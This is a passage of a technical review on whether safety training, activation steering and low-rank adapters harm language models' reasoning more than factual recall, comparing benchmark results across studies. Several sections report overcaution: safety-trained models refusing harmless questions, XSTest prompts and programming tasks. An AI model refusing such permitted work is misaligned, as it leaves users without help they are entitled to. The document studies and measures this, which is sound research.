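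Maraia and colleagues' steering method suppresses the content of an argument and keeps its form, so they expected it to harm factual recall more than reasoning. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy did fall more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in abstract algebra and formal logic. The method isn't a safety modification, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that any disturbance of the activations must harm reasoning most.

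The size of the difference is less certain because the comparison uses raw accuracy. Algebra and logic are harder subjects, so a model often starts closer to guessing and has fewer points to lose. Under refusal steering, for example, Phi-3 Mini lost more points in geography (41) than in formal logic (29), but after correcting for guessing, it kept 27% of its geography score and only 6% of its formal logic score.

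### Steering only when a condition is met

Harmless problems don't need steering, so the obvious remedy is not to steer on them. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to check each prompt before Phi-3 Mini ran, and steered only if the classifier labeled the prompt unsafe. Otherwise the model ran as usual, without the autoencoder.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
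|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always steered, at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Steered if labeled unsafe | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

This recovered nearly all of the loss on both benchmarks and kept about three quarters of the gain in refusals. The remaining 2.6-point loss on MMLU may come from harmless questions that the classifier labeled unsafe. If steering lowered accuracy on those questions as much as constant steering did on MMLU overall, the classifier must have flagged about 8% of the test.

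The figures probably overstate safety somewhat, because the classifier came from the Wild Guard project and the prompts came from its test set. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the classifier also escapes the steering. Conditional steering doesn't weaken the intervention, so a legitimate calculation that the classifier mislabels is still steered at full strength. As with circuit breakers, GSM8K can't measure this effect.

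Herbster and colleagues apply the condition to each token instead of the whole prompt. They take the unit direction v̂ for a trait such as honesty and compute ρ = h·v̂, which measures how far the activations point in that direction. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest answers supplies a threshold m. If ρ is at least m, the token stays as it is. Otherwise, one version moves ρ to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold,

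h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂,

so a token just below the threshold barely moves and one far below it moves a long way. With α = 1 this is an exact mirror image. The experiments used larger values to push harder.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty score | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector on every token | 75 | About 69% | 78 | About 75% |
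| Move to a target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Reflect | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

A language model scored the traits from 0 to 100 by judging answers given under the malicious instructions. Reflection preserved MMLU best but restored the least honesty and compassion, so its advantage may come partly from having a weaker effect.

Moving tokens to a target preserved MMLU scores fairly well when steering for compassion, but did worse than the fixed vector when steering for honesty. On this model, activations for neutral text often fall around or below the honesty threshold, so the method treated ordinary exam questions as dishonest and corrected them. Applying a condition to each token helps only if it reliably leaves harmless text unchanged. Nobody has shown whether it does so in a long mathematical derivation, since Herbster and colleagues tested neither GSM8K nor MATH-500.

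### Keeping the change out of the way of harmless inputs

A different approach computes the push from the activations themselves, so that it vanishes on harmless inputs without a yes-or-no decision. The fixed vector gives way to a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh.

Suppose the columns of a matrix H are the activations for many harmless prompts. If ΔH = 0, the push is zero for each of those prompts and for every weighted sum of their activations. Training adjusts Δ within this constraint to make Δh point towards refusal when h comes from a harmful prompt. AlphaSteer, a 2026 method that Herbster and colleagues mention among earlier work, uses this kind of constraint, called a null-space constraint, for refusal steering. The constraint resembles the gradient correction in SAVeR² but protects activations instead of weights.

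In practice, harmless activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so a method has to choose directions where that component is very small. Steering therefore still changes the activations on harmless prompts slightly. The guarantee also covers only activations like those in H. If H came from short chat prompts, a long derivation could produce activations that the guarantee doesn't cover, which is the retain-set problem again. A direct test would build H with and without worked mathematics and compare GSM8K scores.

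Two experiments with simpler methods suggest that the benefit may be hard to separate from the damage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried attention steering, which makes selected attention heads (separate units in a layer's attention part) give more weight to a system prompt about refusing harmful requests. They first chose 64 heads by how much each reduced toxic output. Compared with the system prompt alone, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 69.5% to 91.6%, but MMLU fell from 68.0% to 56.3% and GSM8K from 83.5% to 69.1%. The model kept 73% of its MMLU score, after correction for guessing, and 83% of its GSM8K score, much like Phi-3 Mini under mild feature steering.

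They then chose only from heads that had little effect on a separate multiple-choice test. The benchmark scores barely changed, but refusals only reached 70.8%, so avoiding the damage also removed the benefit. This doesn't prove that the benefit and the damage are inseparable, because a method that can choose among all directions has far more freedom than one that chooses among whole heads.

The other experiment tested whether a blocked direction stays blocked. Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their trait vectors, so adding the vectors should no longer have affected refusal. This reduced the vectors' effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can recreate a component removed earlier. A push that is only approximately zero might leave later layers something to recreate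 the component from, but a push of exactly zero would not.

### Predicting the damage in advance

Developers usually discover side effects by steering a model and testing it, which is slow when an autoencoder has tens of thousands of features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asks whether measurements that take little compute can identify which features cause side effects before steering.

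The reasoning starts from a small push. If steering adds αd to the activations, the change in some later feature j is approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ·d,

where gⱼ is the gradient of that feature, the direction in which it responds most strongly. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many features. Duan therefore measured how crowded each feature's surroundings are, which other features tend to be active with it, and how widely its direction would affect the output probabilities.

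Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages and recording two side effects. One was inconsistency, meaning that adding the same direction changed the output differently in different passages. The other was spread, the number of later features that changed relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The measurements predicted both consistency and spread better than how often or how strongly a feature is active. The relationship was clear in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B and weaker in Gemma-2-2B. Duan then used the predictions to pick features and tested them on new passages. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and had less spread. In Pythia-70M they were reliably more consistent, in Llama-3.1-8B they only had less spread, and in Gemma-2-2B they showed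 a partial benefit in spread. The best predictor differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the method for each one.

Such a screen could be useful because refusal features differ. When each was held at 12 in Phi-3 Mini, the GSM8K score was 35.6% with the feature O'Brien and colleagues chose and 76.9% with the runner-up. But the model also refused fewer unsafe prompts with the runner-up, 79.1% against 96.0%. The comparison is fairer with the first feature turned down to 10, where the model still refused 90.7% of unsafe prompts and scored 70.0% on GSM8K. MMLU was then about the same for both, at 58.6% and 57.5%. Any ranking of features has to compare them at equal safety, because otherwise it will mostly favor features that have a weaker effect on refusal.

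Duan didn't measure recall or reasoning. Duan also steered only once, at the end of a short passage, which is far milder than steering a feature throughout a worked solution. The next step would be to take refusal features with good and bad predictions, adjust each until the model refuses the same share of unsafe prompts, and compare scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K.

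## Do low-rank adapters avoid the damage?

Unlike steering, a low-rank adapter changes the model's weights, but only in a few directions. Several studies find that safety training through an adapter reduces reasoning ability very little, though the low rank may not be the reason.

### What a low-rank change disturbs

A weight matrix W turns an input list of k numbers into an output list of d numbers. An adapter changes it to

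W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where A has r rows of k numbers, B has r columns of d numbers, and α is a fixed scale. The number r is the rank. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W as it was.

For an input x, the adapter changes the output by (α/r)B(Ax). Each entry of Ax is the dot product of x with a row of A, so only the component of x in the span of those rows affects the change. If x is at right angles to all of them, Ax is zero and the output stays the same.

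Suppose r and α are both 1, A is the row (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B is the column (2, −1). The three inputs below have the same length.

| Input x | Ax | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (10, −5) |
| (5, 0, 0) | 3 | (6, −3) |
| (4, −3, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Weight matrices in real models take thousands of input numbers, so a rank-1 change leaves almost every input direction unaffected. If reasoning rarely uses the affected direction, the change should do little harm. But an adapter still has to alter the model enough to make it refuse, and with only one direction available, the change may have to be large. It would then strongly disrupt any reasoning step that needs that direction. These two arguments lead to opposite predictions about low-rank interference, the disturbance that such a change causes to unrelated abilities.

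The algebra alone doesn't settle the matter. If inputs pointed in random directions, the average squared change in the output would be

‖ΔW‖² ‖x‖² / k,

where ΔW is the whole update and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The rank doesn't appear in this formula. A rank-1 update disturbs some inputs a lot and others hardly at all, while a high-rank update of the same size spreads the disturbance more evenly. Rank can therefore change the average damage only because real activations favor some directions over others, and the result depends on which directions the adapter picks.

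### Refusal training with rank 1

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) is the best-known evidence for adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that did so much damage in *Safety Tax*. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with rank-1 adapters in the feed-forward layers. They tested reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each score is the average share of correct answers over eight attempts at every question, which makes results on a test as short as AIME somewhat steadier.

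Full fine-tuning made the models safer but lowered their reasoning scores. The adapters made all three models about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model scored slightly lower in programming and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety as refusal of plain harmful requests and did not test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

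They also measured how many directions full fine-tuning had changed. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, σ. The stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest. Ten equally strong directions give a stable rank of 10, and one strong direction with many faint ones gives a value just above 1. For most layers of the 14B model, the update from full fine-tuning had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that most of those directions were unnecessary for refusing and interfered with reasoning.

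Of the adapter ranks tested on the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and came close to the best on GPQA, so higher ranks brought little or no benefit.

The adapter's position also mattered. Adding adapters to the attention parts as well as the feed-forward parts made little difference. Each feed-forward part in these models has three matrices, with gate and up projections that expand the list of activations and a down projection that shrinks it again. An adapter on the up projection alone was often as good as adapters on all three, and better on the programming tests, while one on the down projection alone was noticeably worse. Restricting the adapters to the middle 16 of the model's 48 layers (17 to 32) did not lower scores on AIME and GPQA and lowered programming scores slightly. Using 16 early or 16 late layers gave a worse balance between safety and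 reasoning.

These experiments show that refusal training can avoid damaging reasoning, but not whether it damages reasoning more or less than recall, because none of the tests measures recall on its own. The programming results also need caution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions. The standard test software hides these refusals by starting the answer for the model, so the two researchers removed that opening. They suspect it explains some odd programming scores in the SafeChain study, where the original reasoning model scored unusually low and a safety-trained one unusually high.

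### A theory of spare rank

To explain the benefit, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze a simplified model that learns two linear tasks in sequence, first a base task that stands for reasoning and then one that stands for safety. Full fine-tuning on the safety task leaves this model no better at the base task than one that always predicts zero. This happens because the safety task's inputs contain a little random noise along the directions that the base task uses. The correct answers don't depend on the noise, so training gradually erases the weights that respond to it.

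A rank-r adapter can change the weights in only r directions. Training uses as many of these as the safety task needs, and any left over cancel the strongest parts of the base task. If Δ is the number left over and D is the stable rank of the base task, the loss on the base task is at most about Δ/D of the worst case. With four spare directions, that is 3% when D is 118.5 and 26% when D is 15.5. A complicated ability, spread over many directions, should therefore tolerate a poorly chosen rank better than a simple one.

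The proof assumes that the two tasks use directions at right angles, which is much of what needs explaining. It also describes training that has converged, whereas the real runs lasted five or ten epochs. The theory gives no clear reason to expect more damage to reasoning than to recall. Xue and Mirzasoleiman treat reasoning as high-dimensional on intuitive grounds, but a model's stock of facts could well occupy many directions too.

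They expected instruction following to be a simpler and therefore more fragile ability than reasoning, and tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without special reasoning training. As they predicted, the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance. But this model was also far smaller than the others, and they used different tests to evaluate it. The next study found that adapters worked well on four larger chat models.

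### Was it the rank?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained both kinds of model with the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for adapters, after finding that a high rate in full fine-tuning tended to cause severe forgetting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate for full fine-tuning was 50 times as high as theirs, so some of the damage they attribute to rank may come from the learning rate.

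Whether adapters forget less than full fine-tuning can depend on the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) trained Llama models on mathematics and measured the change in their general ability. When each method used the learning rate that gave its best mathematics score, adapters learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At a smaller learning rate, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less. Adapters of rank 64 also forgot more than adapters of rank 256, but the learning rate may explain this difference, because training at rank 256 failed at the highest learning rate and those adapters used a lower one.

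Adapters may also forget less because they learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with adapters, but average final accuracy was also lower with adapters (59.5% versus 64.5%). Adapters don't always prevent forgetting, either. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model that learned competition mathematics through an ordinary adapter lost about 5.5 points on its earlier tasks.

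Less training doesn't explain Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result, since they trained the adapters for ten epochs and used five for full fine-tuning. Smaller updates don't seem to explain the adapters' advantage in general either. Mou and colleagues found in two models that adapters changed most layers more than full fine-tuning did, yet did less harm. At the last token of each prompt, adapters also shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. By the formula for random inputs, a bigger update should have shifted activations more on harmless prompts. The adapters' updates must therefore lie in directions that those prompts make little use of, which supports the more hopeful prediction about low-rank changes.

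The evidence on rank is contradictory. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks could damage performance slightly more and that very large ones weakened the safety gain, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman found rank 1 best or nearly best. Neither group reports varying the rank while holding the size of the update fixed. The scaling factor α/r falls as rank rises, and according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) this makes the update's size depend mainly on α, though only as a tendency.

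A high-rank adapter may not use many directions. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that ordinary adapters concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their rank allows. Training that encouraged a wider spread made three models better at predicting Wikipedia text than ordinary adapters did, at every tested rank of 16 or more. This was not safety training, but the result supports the prediction that concentrated changes do more damage. Using fewer directions can therefore either reduce or increase damage, so a low rank doesn't guarantee protection.

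### Recall and reasoning after refusal training

Mou and colleagues tested both knowledge and worked mathematics in four chat models after training them on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. For one version, they updated all the weights using only this safety data. For another, they added 12,000 ordinary examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction collection. For a third, they trained an adapter on the safety data alone. The table shows the share of its original scores that each version kept, with MMLU corrected for guessing.

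| Model | Test | Full, safety data only | Full, with general examples | Adapter, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| | MATH-500 | 85% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Below 0% | 130% | 97% |
| | MATH-500 | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | Below 0% | 96% | 89% |
| | MATH-500 | 4% | 144% | 126% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU | 40% | 98% | 96% |
| | MATH-500 | 79% | 87% | 95% |

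With safety data alone, full fine-tuning appears to have damaged recall far more than reasoning in Llama and the larger Qwen model. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, well below chance. But the model had to write its answer, and the evaluator counted an answer as correct only if it began with the correct letter. Mou and colleagues saw these models refuse many harmless instructions, so refusals and badly formatted answers probably account for much of the drop. When the training included general examples, Llama's score rose from 54.5% to 63.4%. Since 12,000 examples are unlikely to have added nine points' worth of knowledge, the original model was probably also losing marks for its format.

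The versions trained with general examples avoid most of that problem, and among them the two Qwen models fit the claimed asymmetry well. They kept 97% and 98% of their MMLU scores but only 86% and 87% of their MATH-500 scores. Each solved almost 50 fewer of the 500 problems, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Llama's drop of 19 problems could be noise. Mistral solved 22 more, but it had solved only 50 before.

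The Qwen asymmetry disappeared with adapters. The smaller model solved five fewer problems and the larger one 19 fewer, but neither was a clear loss. In Mistral, the adapter lowered the MMLU score from 56.8% to 53.4% but didn't lower the mathematics score.

The adapters were not quite as safe, though. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, 7.8% of attacks succeeded against the smaller Qwen model with an adapter, compared with 0.05% after full fine-tuning on safety data alone and 40.1% for the original model. The version trained with general examples is a better comparison because it was less safe on this test than the adapter version, with 16.3% of attacks succeeding, and also worse at mathematics. Weaker safety training therefore can't fully explain the adapter version's advantage in mathematics.

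Full fine-tuning can also preserve reasoning, so changing every weight doesn't by itself cause the damage. Mou and colleagues updated all of the smaller Qwen model's weights with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor a safe answer over a harmful one for the same prompt. They did this in three rounds, each with new kinds of jailbreak. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 21.4%, while the model's MATH-500 score went from 71.2% to 70.0%. An adapter trained on refusals in the same three rounds lowered the attack success rate further, to 14.6%, and scored almost the same on MATH-500, at 70.2%.

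Adapters don't reliably protect reasoning. Xie, Zhang and colleagues used them for the plain refusal training that lowered Llama-3's GSM8K score but not its MMLU score, while the adapters in circuit breakers did almost no damage.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

A subspace is the set of all directions built by combining a few chosen ones. Mou and colleagues explain their results by arguing that adapters put safety in a subspace nearly at right angles to the one the model uses for its other abilities. They tested this by comparing each of the eight strongest input directions of an update with each of the eight strongest of the original matrix, using the cosine between them. In the matrices with the greatest overlap, the largest cosine was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

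Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a low value like the one for adapters is normal for unrelated directions. The overlap under full fine-tuning is more interesting. The test also covers only eight directions, while a weight matrix uses far more, and reasoning could depend on the weaker ones left out. A square matrix of full rank responds to every input direction, so no update can be at right angles to everything it uses.

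Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a smaller contrast. Their adapters overlapped less with the original weights than full fine-tuning did in most modules, but sometimes only slightly. They then tried penalizing the overlap during training, which gave similar results regardless of the penalty's weight. They also tried removing the parts of a finished rank-4 update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This made the 14B model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the update by as much as a quarter. The best version beat the ordinary adapter on AIME and GPQA and was slightly better on MBPP, but it was slightly worse on HumanEval. If overlap with the strongest directions were the main cause of damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

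*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the existence of a separate safety subspace. It finds that directions with a strong effect on behavior amplify both useful and harmful output, and that useful and harmful prompts activate overlapping regions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) likewise argues that safety-related directions are tangled with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard for an ordinary adapter to find good ones. It proposes initializing the adapter from sparse autoencoder features, where the concepts are easier to separate.

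These findings don't rule out adapters that preserve mathematical performance. The direction an adapter uses can represent more than safety, as long as harmful requests activate it strongly and algebra problems don't. Harmless questions about poisons or computer security could still activate it, and neither MATH-500 nor GSM8K would reveal this.

Mou and colleagues do provide some evidence that safety is unusually easy to add. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 examples of finance or programming, and both adapters damaged general performance more than the safety adapter did. Both also overlapped more with the original weights. However, learning to refuse may just require less change than learning a profession's vocabulary and methods, whether or not safety has a subspace of its own.

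### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained adapters on ordinary text about good conduct, unlike the adapters discussed so far, which learned from harmful requests. They used Anthropic's published constitution, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, to generate about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI acts on those values. A control set of about the same size came from a handbook on careful work, with no ethical content. They trained a rank-4 adapter on each set and subtracted the control adapter from the constitutional one to get a rank-8 "difference adapter". The subtraction is meant to remove the effects of style and format that both sets share.

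The adapters were trained on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and added to its chat version without further training. The difference adapter lowered the success rates of two multi-turn attacks by about 30 points on average. The table gives the original scores and the average change over three training runs. BigCodeBench tests practical programming, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

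| Adapter | MMLU | GSM8K | BigCodeBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 96.2% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Control | −2.9 | 0.0 | −6.6 | −9.8 |
| Constitutional | −6.1 | −2.4 | −24.4 | −17.5 |
| Difference | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |

Lowet and Kurzeja describe the costs on MMLU and GSM8K as small or absent. The MMLU loss looks real, because all three difference adapters lost between 4.0 and 4.4 points, each with a margin of error of 2.4. After correction for guessing, the adapted models kept 91% of the original MMLU score and 98% of the original GSM8K score. This is the reverse of the claim that reasoning suffers more than recall, but the GSM8K test had only 200 questions and the model started with a nearly perfect score. A harder mathematics test might have revealed a loss.

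The programming result is strong evidence that a change in few directions can be harmful. The rank-4 constitutional adapter has about 213,000 weights, in a model with 4.7 billion, and changes only eight matrices. Yet it reduced the model's BigCodeBench score by more than half. The learning rate was hundreds of times higher than the one Mou and colleagues used, and training ran for up to 16 epochs on about 45 million tokens, so the adapters may have made much larger changes in the directions available to them. Lowet and Kurzeja don't report the size of the updates, so this is a guess.

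It is also unclear whether the model lost programming ability. When Lowet and Kurzeja trained difference adapters directly on the chat model, it often refused BigCodeBench tasks. The versions trained on the base model often complied, but some refusals may still affect their scores. Lowet and Kurzeja also ran BigCodeBench with the reasoning trace off and GSM8K with it on, so the gap between the two tests could reflect the missing trace as well as the change of subject.

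The control adapter helps separate the damage done by training on the values from the damage done by additional training in general. It lowered the tool-use score by 9.8 points, more than half the loss from the constitutional adapter, even though its training text was about things like gardening and home repair. In programming, its loss was only about a quarter of the constitutional adapter's. Most studies of refusal training lack such a control, so they can't measure how much of the damage any training of the same length and style would have done.

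As with steering, a developer can make an adapter stronger or weaker while the model runs, by multiplying its update by a constant. Lowet and Kurzeja tried strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and found that stronger settings blocked more attacks but caused more over-refusal. They did not measure mathematics or knowledge at these settings. Because reasoning scores can collapse abruptly under stronger steering, a developer who plans to adjust an adapter in use should test it at the strongest setting they intend to allow.

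## Has the model lost the ability to reason, or stopped using it?

A lower score can mean that a model can no longer solve a problem, or that it still could but doesn't write a correct answer. For example, some models with constitutional adapters refused programming tasks, and a refusal gets the same score as a faulty program.

A model's score can vary widely even when its weights stay the same. Before any safety training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 69.8% on MATH-500 in *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) and 94.8% in *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). This 25-point gap must come from how the two teams ran and graded the test, and it is larger than many of the losses that researchers attribute to safety training.

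### Why a one-letter test misses these failures

A model can score lower on a reasoning test without losing any ability if it reasons for less time, gives its answer in a form the grader can't read, runs out of tokens (often by repeating itself), or refuses a harmless question.

All four of these can happen on GSM8K or MATH-500, but not when the evaluator only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, as in the original MMLU procedure, because then the model writes nothing.

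Suppose a share q of a model's responses contain no usable answer, and the model gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

(1 − q)a.

If a quarter of its responses became unusable, a model that used to solve 80% of GSM8K would drop to 60%, while its MMLU score wouldn't move. This would look just like the claimed pattern of reasoning being damaged more than recall. Shorter thinking instead lowers accuracy on the usable responses, because the network has fewer written intermediate results to work from, but it has little effect on questions that need no working.

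### Shorter thinking

Jeung and colleagues trained two R1-Distill models on DirectRefusal, in which every reasoning trace is the same short sentence. They also ran the original models, with their weights unchanged, and closed the thinking block as soon as it opened.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 94.8% | 54.6% | 14 of 30 |
| 7B, after DirectRefusal | 85.0% | 38.9% | 8 of 30 |
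| 7B, original with thinking closed | 81.2% | 37.4% | 7 of 30 |
| 8B, original | 90.4% | 44.4% | 16 of 30 |
| 8B, after DirectRefusal | 86.6% | 41.4% | 11 of 30 |
| 8B, original with thinking closed | 86.2% | 45.5% | 12 of 30 |

The trained models scored almost the same as the untrained ones that weren't allowed to think. An empty thinking block can't erase an ability, so the simplest explanation is that DirectRefusal mostly taught the models to skip their thinking. The timings agree, since the DirectRefusal models spent much less time on the reasoning tests. MMLU scores rose slightly, from 52.5% to 52.7% and from 53.3% to 53.7%. The 7B model is therefore a clear case of the asymmetry in which changed behavior could account for nearly all of the loss. (Matching totals don't prove that the models failed on the same problems, though.)

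The same explanation fits some of the results in *Safety Tax*. DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15 points there, and Jeung and colleagues found that closing the block lowered it by 13 points. After DirectRefusal, the model scored 40.40%, exactly the same as the chat model without reasoning training. The match is partly luck, because 40.40% is 80 correct answers out of 198, and chance alone typically moves such a score by about seven answers. The other two models ended with 70 and 69 correct answers, not clearly different from 80.

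But s1.1-32B, one of those two, also ended far below the chat model on MATH-500, which a simple return to the chat model's behavior can't explain. The chat model writes its working in the answer, whereas a model trained on a one-sentence thought and a short reply may not write its working in either the thought or the reply.

A short trace does little harm if the model works through the problem elsewhere in its output. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that skipping the thinking block can beat thinking under a limited token budget, but the model still writes out a solution after the empty block. The wording inside the block also affects accuracy. When Jeung and colleagues filled it with the statement that the question needed little thought, the 8B model scored 66.4% on MATH-500, 20 points lower than with an empty block.

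SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning trace on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the trace unconstrained. The SafePath paper compares this opening with two others on the 8B model, using the same training settings. After training, the model scored 84.0% on MATH-500 with the SafePath sentence, 75.8% with a sentence declining to answer for safety reasons, and 47.6% with "I think it's a harmful request." On a harmless problem about exchange rates, the models trained on the last two openings stopped without solving it. Because the training differed only in one sentence, the 36-point gap between the highest and lowest MATH-500 scores is hard to explain as lost ability. On GPQA, where the model only has to choose one of four options, scores fell by at most three points with any of the openings.

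Leaving the trace out of refusals entirely also does harm. *ThinkSafe* kept full traces on harmless examples but removed them from refusals, and the 8B R1-Distill model averaged 64.1% on reasoning instead of 67.6%. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's learned behavior, though they didn't test this directly. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that safety examples without traces either failed to make models safer or made their reasoning worse.

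### Unreadable answers and scores below guessing

Grading can go wrong even for unmodified models. Xie, Huang and colleagues measured 19.2% on MATH-500 for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Mou and colleagues measured 71.2% for what appears to be the same model. A likely cause is a grading setup that suits reasoning models but not chat models.

Safety training can also raise a score for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-8B scored 94.2% on MATH-500 but only 85.3% on the much easier GSM8K. After training on STAR-1, which consists of harmful requests, it scored 90.3% on GSM8K. Those examples are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so the original model was probably losing marks for how it wrote its answers.

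Multiple-choice scores give a way to estimate how many answers are unusable. If usable answers are at least as accurate as guessing, a score s below the guessing rate g implies that

q ≥ 1 − s/g.

After R1-ACT training, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%. If its usable answers were at least as accurate as guessing, at least 57% of its responses contained no usable answer. By the same reasoning, Phi-3 Mini's score of 0.26% on the four-option MMLU under the most extreme steering implies that at least 99% of its responses contained none.

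In the extreme case, the model that Wang, Fan and colleagues unlearned with NPO scored 0% on GPQA. Random guessing would have got about 50 of the 198 questions right, so weaker reasoning alone doesn't explain the zero. A model could score zero by always choosing a wrong letter, but to do that reliably it would have to recognize the right one. The zero is evidence that the model's output was broken, and it doesn't show whether the model kept any ability to reason.

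NPO doesn't always have this effect. Jeung and colleagues applied it to the 8B R1-Distill model, using harmful questions with full traces and answers, and describe the balance of safety and performance as reasonable. (They also tried circuit breakers on that model, a rare test of the defense on a reasoning model, and found that it protected poorly against jailbreaks.)

### Repetition and running out of tokens

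Long answers give a model more opportunities to get stuck. In their study of models that read images and text, Li, Yao and colleagues often saw R2MU, the method that scrambles reasoning traces, produce endless repetitions of "wait" or "thinking". Qwen-2.5-VL-7B could no longer write sensibly at length about people it was supposed to remember, but it retained most of the facts and did much better on short answers. Its accuracy on questions about those people fell from 54.1% to 52.8% for classification and from 30.0% to 28.5% for fill-in-the-blank.

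Steering the same model without protection for reasoning, however, badly damaged short answers too. It lowered the classification score to 34.0% and the fill-in-the-blank score to 17.0%, so broken long output can't be the whole explanation in this case.

A model can also run out of tokens while writing sensible text. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) found that the share of GPQA answers exceeding the length limit rose from 18.2% to 49.6% after a round of ordinary fine-tuning. That training was meant to make the model stop thinking on time, but the developers had selected examples with long traces, which taught the model to use phrases such as "Alternatively" that prolong a trace. Safety examples with long traces could have the same side effect.

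How much truncation matters depends on the token limit. The traces in *Beyond Safe Answers* averaged about 3,700 tokens on MATH-500, so the 5,000-token limit in the study by Xie, Huang and colleagues could cut off many longer solutions. The problem is worse on AIME, where a 1.5B R1-Distill model averaged about 17,000 thinking tokens in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025).

### Refusing harmless questions

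XSTest measures over-refusal with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. If over-refusal caused the losses in mathematics, models that refuse more of XSTest should lose more on MATH-500.

| Study | Model and training | Harmless prompts refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Safe Answers* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SafeChain | 4.4% → 3.4% | 69.8% → 56.0% |
| *Beyond Safe Answers* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, STAR-1 | 4.4% → 34.8% | 69.8% → 77.4% |
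| *ThinkSafe* | Qwen3-1.7B, DirectRefusal | 1.2% → 61.6% | 88.9% → 88.1% |
| Xie, Huang and colleagues | s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 0% → 50.8% | 81.4% → 54.3% |
| Xie, Huang and colleagues | s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 0% → 18.8% | 81.4% → 20.0% |

Refusals don't explain the drop in math scores. SafeChain lowered the MATH-500 score by 14 points without adding refusals, while Qwen3-1.7B came to refuse most XSTest prompts but lost less than a point. At least in these models, over-refusal evidently occurs mainly on the subjects that trigger it. It may still explain losses on tests that touch those subjects, including programming and biology.

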